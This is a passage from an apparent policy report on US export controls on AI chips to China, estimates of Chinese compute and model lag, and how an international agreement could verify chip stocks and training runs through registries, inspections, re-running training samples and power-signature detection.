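| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Unknown |
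| **Total China can use** | **2.8 million** | 1.8–4.8 million | |

A second ChinaTalk article started from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk is confident in the figure only to within an order of magnitude. The figure doesn't subtract chips that have burned out, and using Epoch AI's higher median estimate for smuggling would add about 200,000.

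A reader of the first article pointed out another possible check, a speech in which a Chinese official said the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025 (one petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s if the government counts 16-bit operations, or 0.8 million if it counts 8-bit ones. The higher figure is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China.

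Analysts can easily count the same chip twice. If an American cloud company rents out chips in Malaysia to ByteDance, a table of owners would list them as American, a table of locations as Malaysian, and a table of users as Chinese. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner and leaves out smuggled ones, so analysts can't simply add its figure for China to an estimate of rentals and smuggling. Chips that a Malaysian company bought, rented to Chinese customers and later sent to China could also appear in two rows of the table above.

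Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of about seven to one. If the world has 20 million H100e, the total that ChinaTalk cites, the United States has about 14.4 million and China about 2 million. Counting rented chips as Chinese brings the ratio below five to one, and it falls a little further if some of those chips are in American data centers.

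The gap in new production is even wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100e in 2026 and Nvidia to make 23 million. Google's chips, made with Broadcom, added about 2 million H100e in the third quarter.

National totals are a poor guide to the size of individual clusters, which matters for training the largest models. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100e, about 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China may have larger sites that outsiders don't know about. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because little information about them is public.

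These estimates show that China has far less compute than the United States, but not how much of the difference is due to the controls. American companies might well have outspent Chinese ones even without the controls. The best evidence that the controls matter is unmet demand. In six months, companies asked BIS for permission to ship 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs to China, which would provide more compute than the whole country was using. Some of those requests were probably inflated, since a company that expects officials to cut its order has a reason to ask for more.

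### Weaker models

The leading American models are closed, available only through their developers' services, while the best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so anyone can download them. Researchers therefore often use the lag of open models behind closed ones as a proxy for China's lag behind the United States. This proxy is rough because Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed and American companies have also released open models.

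Researchers measure the lag by finding when a closed model first matched an open model's score. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap heavily, so an average over many models is more reliable than any one comparison. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points.

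The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared models only on cyber tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The table adds newer results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Date | Tested by | Skill | Lag of open models |
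|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 2025 | AISI | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The estimates show no clear trend. The general lag grew slightly, while AISI's estimate of the cyber lag shrank. Epoch AI's October figure for cyber is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two organizations use different tests.

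How close Chinese models appear to be to US models depends heavily on the test. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart found the model far behind the leading US models at attacking software.

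Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch AI's index, the true lag might be closer to eight months than four. But the private results may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which don't always run them at full quality.

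### Why a short lag doesn't show that the controls failed

A lag of several months seems small given a sevenfold difference in compute. Compute sales are growing 2.5-fold a year, so a sevenfold difference equals about two years of growth. If model capability depended only on compute, and Chinese developers used theirs as American developers do, Chinese models should be roughly two years behind.

Chinese and American models differ much less in capability than in training compute, because compute isn't the only thing that affects capability. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and, more speculatively, that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about 11 times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out five months after GPT-5 and scored less than 2 points lower. Moonshot benefited from better training methods, some of which other companies had published.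 Chinese developers may also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's outputs. The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain Kimi K3's uneven results, since it transfers common skills more easily than rare ones.

None of these shortcuts requires many chips, so export controls don't prevent them. But with more compute, Chinese developers could have used the same shortcuts and also trained larger models, which might have shortened the lag further. Nobody can observe that alternative, and the same reasoning could excuse almost any result, so supporters of the controls shouldn't count a long lag as proof of success either.

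Model scores also don't measure how many people a company can serve. Running a popular model takes a lot of compute, so a chip shortage might limit sales before it limits model quality. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Lower prices and a different home market could explain much of this gap, so it is only weak evidence of a chip shortage.

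### Less military use

Military use is the official reason for the controls, but it is where the public evidence is weakest. The evidence shows who bought chips or got approval to buy them, including universities and companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, but not how they used them. These buyers may use the chips for civilian work, such as medical research at a university or games at Tencent.

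Controls on total compute are also poorly suited to this aim. A military laboratory that wants 1,000 H100s for simulations needs less than 0.1 percent of the compute already in China. The controls would have to be almost perfect to stop it from getting so few chips, and it could still use Huawei's chips or adapt an open-weight model. The controls are more likely to affect the military indirectly, by delaying the best Chinese models or making them expensive to run at scale. Intelligence agencies may know whether this has happened, but they have published no such finding.

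### The case for tight controls

Supporters of tight controls point out that China can't replace American chips soon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States exported three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies could then build some of the world's largest data centers and compete with American companies abroad. CNAS (2026) adds that chip production now limits how fast anyone can build data centers, so the United States has more reason to direct every chip to its most valuable use.

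The controls cost Nvidia revenue. China used to provide 13 percent of it, and Jensen Huang valued the Chinese market at $50 billion for 2026, or about $12.5 billion a quarter. But Nvidia's total revenue in the quarter to 25 October was $115.8 billion, roughly double that of a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Partner countries such as Malaysia have a stronger complaint than Nvidia, because they must meet the new license requirements but have less to gain from an American lead.

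Critics reply that tight controls bring a temporary advantage but create a permanent rival. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones, and argues that the center of AI development could move to China. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has already replaced Nvidia, on paper, as the main source of AI compute in China. This is a serious long-term risk, but Huawei would have to make far more chips to supply the rest of the world as well.

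### The case for controlled sales

A middle position is to sell China good chips but not the best ones, so that Chinese developers keep writing software for American hardware and Huawei earns less. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the H200 policy in January 2026, arguing that controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem".

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, replies that Beijing can create demand for Huawei's chips whatever the United States sells, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. The events of 2026 support this, since China rationed the chips that the United States offered. Selling chips to keep China dependent works only if China accepts that dependence, and its government is trying hard to avoid it.

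Controlled sales also need officials who are willing to refuse. Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 exports faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In six months, BIS approved exports of at least as much compute as Huawei is expected to make in all of 2026.

### The case for ending most controls

If Chinese models are only months behind and Chinese chips are improving, the controls may achieve too little to justify the burden they impose. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate China as equal to the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, but well behind in chips and cloud computing. A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. More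 recently, the Chinese company Meituan said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China examines that claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. Ending the controls would also save BIS, exporters and partner governments a lot of work.

Huawei has an interest in saying that the restrictions don't hurt, and its production makes the claim hard to believe. If the United States lifted the chip controls, Beijing allowed imports, and Chinese customers again bought 13 percent of Nvidia's output, they would have received about 3 million H100e in 2026. That is more than three times what Huawei will make that year and slightly more than all the compute China was using at the start of it.

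Lifting the chip controls would also be hard to reverse. The United States can stop selling chips, but it can't recover those it has already sold. Lifting the controls on chipmaking tools would be riskier still, because a factory can use the tools for many years. Someone who doubts the value of the chip controls could therefore, without contradiction, want to keep the tool controls.

### How long the controls can matter

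Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. High-bandwidth memory is the bottleneck for now. In 2028, Nvidia should have about 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get about nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia an advantage of about 100 times, so Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could be around 1 percent of Nvidia's that year if it relied on Chinese memory alone. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as it got from Chinese producers, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

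The forecast is much less certain after 2030. Huawei plans to start stacking layers of logic that year, which would let it fit more transistors into a chip without better lithography machines. A forecaster commenting on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, an online post about Huawei's systems, thought China had a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, because it might have EUV machines by then and be less short of electricity. Goujon and colleagues also put China ahead on energy.

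The controls may stop preventing access to any particular capability much sooner. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year earlier or less. If that continues, export controls can delay China's access to a dangerous capability by perhaps a year or two. After that, they can only limit how widely Chinese companies and agencies use it.

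## Accounting for every chip under an international agreement

Governments that want a lasting limit on AI rather than a delay would need an agreement that also binds the United States. Such an agreement would change what inspectors have to prove. BIS mostly needs to know whether particular chips are still with the buyers that received them. Under an agreement, each party would have to show that its declaration is correct, meaning that the chips it lists exist and are where it says, and complete, meaning that it has no other chips. Completeness is much harder to establish because inspectors can draw a random sample from a list of declared chips but not from undeclared ones.

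Verifiers of an international agreement also face a different opponent, a government instead of a smuggler. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the United States and China could each verify that the other is keeping a bilateral agreement. They assume that a cheating government might spend billions of dollars on a secret AI project and perhaps billions more on hiding it. Unlike a smuggler, a government can also falsify its own customs data, company registers and electricity statistics.

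Most of the inspecting would happen in the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. Chinese or international inspectors would have to count chips in places such as SpaceX's data center in Tennessee. The parties would also have to agree on what to do about chips that military and intelligence agencies hold.

A list of chips is less sensitive than an account of what they are used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that declarations of use would contain AI companies' core secrets, namely model weights and algorithms, while declarations of ownership mainly describe data centers and are less directly useful to a rival. But a list of military data centers would also help an adversary choose targets.

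### What an agreement could limit

| Type of agreement | What inspectors must establish | What a hidden stock of chips would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on chip stocks | How many chips each party has | Exceeding the cap |
| Cap on training runs | Where the chips are, and that nobody uses them for a run above the limit | A forbidden run outside the monitored sites |
| Pause on some development | That nobody is doing the forbidden work, even on a small scale | Continuing the work in secret |

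A cap on stocks is the simplest to check, because inspectors don't need to know what the chips are doing, but it would be hard to negotiate. At the end of 2025 the United States had roughly 14 million H100e and China about 2 million. If both accepted a cap of 5 million, the United States would have to give up about 9 million, while China could more than double its stock. A freeze at current levels would preserve an American lead of about seven to one.

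A cap on the size of training runs lets countries keep their chips and use them for anything else, such as serving customers. Scher and Thiergart studied this type of limit in detail because the size of a run is a rough proxy for how dangerous the resulting model is, and is easier to verify than whether a project is safe. They note that a limit on initial training might miss some dangerous progress, because developers can also improve a model after that training or by giving it more compute when it answers.

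They describe a more ambitious goal, a global pause on frontier development until people understand the safety of advanced AI much better. A hidden stock of chips would also keep its value for longer under a pause. A cluster normally falls behind as competitors build larger ones, but if everyone else has stopped, even an old cluster could produce the world's most capable model.

### Declaring the existing chips

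Scher and Thiergart think governments could start a low-tech system of declarations, inspections and a registry in less than a year if they wanted to. Each country would declare the data centers that house AI chips, count the chips and keep the list up to date, and inspectors would check a random sample. Scher and Thiergart define an AI chip using the technical criteria in the US export controls. Countries would also have to include chips in warehouses and repair shops, or a country could hide working chips by calling them spares.

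Inspectors would then compare the declarations with manufacturers' records:

unexplained chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips declared

Suppose the records of a chip designer and its foundry show that they made 1 million of one model. Owners around the world declare 960,000 and can document that another 25,000 were destroyed, which leaves 15,000 unexplained. Inspectors would begin with the first buyers of those 15,000, whom sales records would identify.

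Records of memory deliveries provide a separate check on the number of chips made. If each chip needs six stacks of HBM, 1 million chips need 6 million stacks. If memory makers delivered 6.6 million stacks for that model, there was enough memory for another 100,000 chips. Someone then has to show that the extra stacks were faulty or are still in storage. A dishonest chip designer would need to falsify its suppliers' books as well as its own. Three companies make almost all HBM, and none is Chinese, so this check should work well for American chips.

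It would work much less well in China. ChinaTalk estimates that about three-quarters of the compute in China at the end of 2025 came from Chinese-made or smuggled chips. The records for the Chinese-made chips are largely in China, apart from those for the dies that TSMC made. Foreign sales records for the smuggled chips don't show who ended up with them.

Inspectors also couldn't work out a Chinese foundry's output just from the number of silicon wafers it processed, because the foundry could understate the share of its chips that work. If 50 percent work and it reports 40 percent, it can hide one in every five working chips. Of the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, that would be 176,000. To prevent this, inspectors would have to be in the factory, count the chips that pass testing and watch workers destroy the rest.

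Companies that hold smuggled chips have a further reason not to declare them, since the US government could use the declaration as evidence against their suppliers. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date. The United States would then have to let some people who violated its export controls go unpunished.

### Registering new chips and moving old ones

New chips are easier to track. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to a data center. Inspectors would also monitor essential equipment such as EUV lithography machines. Scher and Thiergart think this monitoring could prevent secret chip production for years.

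Chip production is growing so fast that the date when registration starts matters a lot. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to make 23 million H100e in 2026, more than the whole world had at the start of the year. If governments had begun registering new chips in January 2026, more than half of the world's compute would be registered by December, even if no older chips had been found.

Scher and Thiergart suggest moving existing chips to a small number of sites with cameras and controlled exits. Companies could still own the chips and use them over a network. Inspectors would have fewer buildings to watch and could easily spot a truck leaving with servers. But the owners would have to pay for the move, and the new sites would need enormous amounts of power. It seems more realistic to monitor the largest data centers where they are and move only the scattered smaller stocks.

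Inspectors could also seal each existing chip in a casing that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it, along with a small, secure processor that confirms the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Each government would have to be confident that the other hadn't built a secret way around these safeguards. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys inside today's chips would withstand an attack by a leading intelligence agency.

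### Searching for undeclared chips

Undeclared chips could be in a secret building or among ordinary servers in a known data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats these as separate problems for inspectors. A secret site needs a source of power and cooling, and satellites may detect the construction. A known data center already has power and cooling. If a cloud company hid 20,000 H100s in a data center that draws 300 megawatts, the chips would use about 28 megawatts, less than 10 percent of the total, and the data center would look no different from outside.

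Scher and Thiergart think it is more reliable to track chips from the factory than to hunt for secret data centers. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, and only a small fraction are likely to hold AI chips. They think a search might work if the agreement covered only sites with more than about 50,000 AI chips. But developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so inspectors might have to look for clusters of 5,000 chips.

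Power companies' records could narrow the search, though in China the state owns many of those companies. Scher and Thiergart have more confidence in whistleblowers and staff interviews. A secret cluster needs electricians, network engineers and researchers, any of whom could reveal it, provided the agreement offers them a safe way to report it and somewhere to go afterwards.

National intelligence agencies could supply leads from their own informants, cyber operations and analysis of the power grid. As in criminal cases, an accusation may expose its source. An agreement could reduce this risk by letting inspectors visit a set number of undeclared sites each year without giving a reason. A government could then send them to a suspicious building without revealing what it knew.

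### What 1 percent could do

Suppose the world had 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and inspectors accounted for 99 percent of them. The remaining 1 percent would be 200,000 H100e. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and a well-run training cluster might achieve 40 percent of that:

200,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

At that rate, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly eight times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, would take 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days. The table shows the same calculation for other margins of error, still assuming all the missing chips are in one working cluster.

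| Share unaccounted for | H100e | Power needed | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ operations | Time for a run the size of GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 28 megawatts | 723 days | 95 days |
| 1% | 200,000 | 280 megawatts | 72 days | 10 days |
| 5% | 1 million | 1,400 megawatts | 14 days | 2 days |

A lot would have to happen for the missing chips to end up in a single cluster. Many of them would have burned out, or would belong to small companies that had filled in a form wrongly. Someone would have to gather the working chips in secret, connect them with thousands of fast network links, and find 280 megawatts of power, along with cooling, spare parts and engineers. The cluster would be about two and a half times the size of Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia. Only a government or a very large company could build it, and it would be hard to hide from satellites.

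The violator could instead use 40 sites with 5,000 chips each. Each site would need only about 7 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data center, but the sites would have to exchange results over much slower links. If the slower links halved the chips' efficiency to 20 percent, the same run would take 145 days. A government that expected to gain a lot from the model might well accept the delay.

A margin of 1 percent is also far too wide for Scher and Thiergart, who suggest that verification should make a forbidden training run take, for example, more than 100 times as long. SpaceX's Colossus 2, with roughly 1.2 million H100e, could finish the run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. For the run to take 1,200 days, the largest hidden cluster could have no more than 12,000 H100e, or 0.06 percent of the world's compute. An inventory can hardly be that precise, since owners of AI chips may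 replace a larger share than that each year because of ordinary faults. Inspectors would have to rely on finding any large hidden cluster instead of accounting for every missing chip.

### The lesson from Iraq

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared at Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad. During the same years, Iraqi scientists were secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. They did some of the work in other buildings at Tuwaitha, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter, and some at sites Iraq had never declared. The outside world learned the extent of the program only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to accept far more intrusive inspections.

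Iraq's declaration had been largely correct but badly incomplete, and inspecting the declared material more often would not have revealed the rest. In 1997 the IAEA approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, under which governments disclose more about their nuclear activities and inspectors can visit other locations and take environmental samples. An agreement on chips would need to give inspectors similar rights from the start, including access to every building at a declared site.

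In some ways chips are harder to inspect than nuclear material. Enriching uranium leaves traces that inspectors can find by wiping a surface with a cloth, whereas Scher and Thiergart note that AI chips have no notable physical attributes and are hard to tell from other computers at a distance. Chips also have millions of legitimate uses. The IAEA can use a fairly stable threshold for the material needed for one bomb, about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Chips have no such threshold because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

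In other ways, chips are easier to monitor than nuclear material. Iraq could try to enrich uranium with equipment it built or bought piecemeal, but no country can secretly build a leading chip industry. A few companies' records cover most of the world's chip supply. A large training run also needs much more electricity than a nuclear weapons laboratory.

The political comparison is less encouraging. Iraq accepted intrusive inspections because it had lost a war, but the United States and China would have to accept them voluntarily while each believed it could win a technological race.

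### Where the US–China talks stand

As of early December 2026, the United States and China are talking about AI but not about counting chips. At a summit in Washington in September, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue, which the Americans call the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round of the dialogue that month, and the next was scheduled for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

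In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says the US and China would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share through the channel. An agreement on compute would need the same kind of mandatory reporting for chips, on a much larger scale.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

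Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). This was a change for Trump, who said at the same summit that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Xi told him that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to a Chinese state media account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's foreign ministry repeated in September that it wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)), which Trump's objection to global regulation seems to rule out.

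Military contacts have grown as well. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defense officials held two days of talks on crisis communication in early November and a maritime working group discussed unsafe encounters later that month. These meetings could build habits that inspectors would need, but disagreement among American officials has slowed a planned memorandum on preventing accidents.

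Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*), and neither government has since announced anything that contradicts him.

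### Do export controls help or hinder an agreement?

Export controls keep advanced chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to join an agreement for it to work. Scher and Thiergart consider this an important advantage. If the United States has 72 percent of recent compute and China 10 percent, an agreement between the two would cover more than four-fifths of it. Controls on chipmaking tools also make it harder for anyone inside or outside the agreement to build a secret supply of chips. Strong controls, combined with good security for model weights, might let the United States limit frontier AI through domestic law alone, at least for a while.

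Export controls also let governments test registries, inspections and location checks before they need them for an international agreement. The results so far look sobering, given the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, but it is better to discover such a weakness through a smuggling case than through a treaty violation.

Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve the discussions, but that lead may make Beijing less willing to talk. According to VOA, the former US official Chris McGuire said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. A government in that position has little reason to accept a limit that would make its disadvantage permanent.

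The controls also damage the records an agreement would depend on. Nvidia's sales data include Chinese companies that buy from it legally, but not those that buy from smugglers. Avellar and Grunewald warn that governments can't easily track or reclaim diverted chips. As China replaces American chips with Huawei's, more of its stock will come from factories that foreign inspectors have never seen. Chinese officials already suspect that American location checks conceal a backdoor, so they are unlikely to accept a verification system designed by BIS.

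Tighter controls could also worsen US–China relations. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts name the November chip rules among the strains on the détente between the two countries. Sky News Arabia reports that US agencies have since warned companies that they could have their assets seized under new Chinese regulations for complying with American export controls, and that the regulations could create risks for firms that try to verify their supply chains. China says that the regulations don't target any country. If the warning is accurate, it could become harder to trace chips through company records in China, even as such tracing becomes more useful.

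Controls on chipmaking tools probably help an agreement more than controls on chips do, since they slow unmonitored production without creating a stock of smuggled chips. The effect of chip controls depends on what the United States asks for in return for relaxing them. It approved the H200 sales without requiring that inspectors have access to the chips after delivery. It could instead offer larger shipments to data centers that accept inspections, and open some American data centers to Chinese inspectors in exchange. China might refuse, as it did with most of the H200s, but the offer would test whether either government is willing to let the other count its chips.

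## Checking what declared chips are used for

A registry might show that 20,000 H100s stayed in their declared data center for three months. The operator could have used them to run existing models for customers or to train a model the size of GPT-5, and their recorded location would be the same. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors also have to check what the chips are used for.

Verifiers would need to know the total number of arithmetic operations the chips performed, since the limit would probably be set in operations. They would also need to know which chips worked together, because 20,000 chips might break the limit if they all trained one model but not if they were split into 200 groups of 100, each training its own small model. Finally, they would have to confirm that the declared computation is the one that ran, because an operator could describe a training run as customer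 service.

Mauricio Baker and colleagues study these problems for projects that use thousands of chips over several months, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the research institute RAND. They divide the inspectors' task into four parts:

- confirm that declared work really happened
- confirm that it followed the rules
- confirm that known data centers did no other large-scale work
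- find any undeclared chips

A cheating government would choose whichever part the inspectors do worst, so doing three of them well doesn't make up for neglecting the fourth.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own if fully developed. They based their assessment on published research and 18 expert interviews, and did not test complete systems.

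| Layer | What it observes | What inspectors must trust | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Code, data and results on the chip | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Common in some form, but probably hackable |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The taps and the computers that analyze their records | Needs new devices and methods of analysis |
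| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signs | The sensors and a secure facility for re-running work | Needs better ways to interpret the signals |
| Whistleblower programs | What employees choose to report | That someone who knows of a violation will report it | Could start soon |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions in what employees say | That accomplices can't all lie convincingly | Could start soon |
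| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages, hacked computers | The agency that makes the accusation | Already in use |

Inspectors could see what a chip is used for most clearly from the chip itself. It could run only approved system software and sign a record of each job. However, Chinese and American inspectors would have to trust chips from each other's companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei. Manufacturers usually can't repair a security flaw in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

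Network taps are separate devices, so both governments can examine their design. A tap on a server might carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could store only a small sample. Taps between individual chips would reveal more, but manufacturers would have to redesign the connections. Nobody yet knows how to prove from such records that a cluster ran only the declared program.

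Sensors avoid both the redesign and the flood of data, but they give only indirect evidence of what a chip is calculating.

The layers that rely on people need little new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models, so a secret project of that size would involve many potential informants. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office secured by the inspectors, with every visit lasting equally long so that the employer can't tell who reported something. Intelligence agencies don't need the other government's cooperation, but third countries may find the agencies' accusations hard to check.

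The layers can reinforce one another. A government that wanted to defeat a chip's security features would need hardware engineers and perhaps help at the factory, and any of these people might reveal the effort. If three independent layers each had a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one would detect it is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 percent.

But some layers share weaknesses. A small, loyal and closely watched team might keep its secret from whistleblower offices, interviewers and spies, and such a team would be easier to assemble if AI systems did more of the engineering. Network taps and sensors may also depend on the same secure facility for analysis. Combining one technical layer with one based on people therefore seems better than relying on two of the same kind.

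### Re-running a sample of the work

Yonadav Shavit, an AI governance researcher, proposed in 2023 that inspectors check training by repeating small parts of it. He built on an earlier technique called proof-of-learning. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the training code and data. An inspector picks some intervals at random, loads the weights from the start of each one, runs the declared code on the declared data, and checks whether the result matches the weights saved at the end.

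Suppose a 90-day training run is divided into 10,000 intervals of about 13 minutes each, and the developer has falsified 5 percent of them. The formula for finding missing chips applies here, so inspectors who re-run 59 randomly chosen intervals have a 95 percent chance of including at least one false interval. This repeats only 0.6 percent of the original computation, or about 13 hours of work for a cluster of the same size. Inspectors could check chips used to serve customers in the same way, by re-running a random sample of requests.

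An honest developer's results may still not match exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds back to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips add numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from one run to the next.

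Baker and colleagues think developers who run models for customers could make results exactly repeatable with little overhead, for example by using whole-number arithmetic and recording every random choice. For training, inspectors may have to accept small differences in results, which leaves some room for cheating.

A dishonest developer could also invent a record of a run that never happened, or falsify so few intervals that sampling would probably miss them. Inspectors would also need tests that take little compute, so that they could check every interval. They might require the developer to use the training data in a verifiably random order, or check that the model fits the data it was just trained on especially well. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defenses.

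### Accounting for the remaining time

Re-running can confirm that declared work was real, but the chips may also have done something else. To rule that out, inspectors would compare the declared work with the time the chips had available:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × share of peak speed achieved)

Suppose a data center with 20,000 H100s declares that it performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, when it had 14.4 million chip-hours available. If the chips achieved 30 percent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, the work took about 13.9 million chip-hours, nearly all the time available. If they achieved 40 percent, it took 10.4 million, leaving 4 million unexplained. In those hours, the chips could have performed about 5.7 × 10²⁴ more operations at the same speed, nearly as many as Epoch AI estimates Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5.

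The result depends heavily on how efficiently the operator ran the declared work. Baker and colleagues report that chips run at anywhere from under 1 percent to around 90 percent of their peak speed, depending on the task. Inspectors who assume too low a speed leave room for secret training, while assuming too high a speed makes an honest operator with inefficient software look guilty. Sensors could narrow the range by showing what kind of work the chips were doing.

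### Telling training from customer service

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that when many chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. Running a trained model for customers usually produces a different pattern of power use.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes two earlier experiments that used such differences to detect training. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the electric current flowing into a chip and identified training with 97 percent accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari used readings from the chip's own counters and reached 98 percent. When the researchers disguised the training, detection fell to 48–88 percent in the first experiment and 43 percent in the second for the hardest disguises. A further test raised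 detection in the first experiment back to at least 98 percent.

Kimpson used a different approach that doesn't require inspectors to anticipate every disguise. He recorded an H200's current while it did permitted work, then had software raise an alarm whenever the current looked different. The software detected all 188 scored episodes of training that he had hidden among customer service, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

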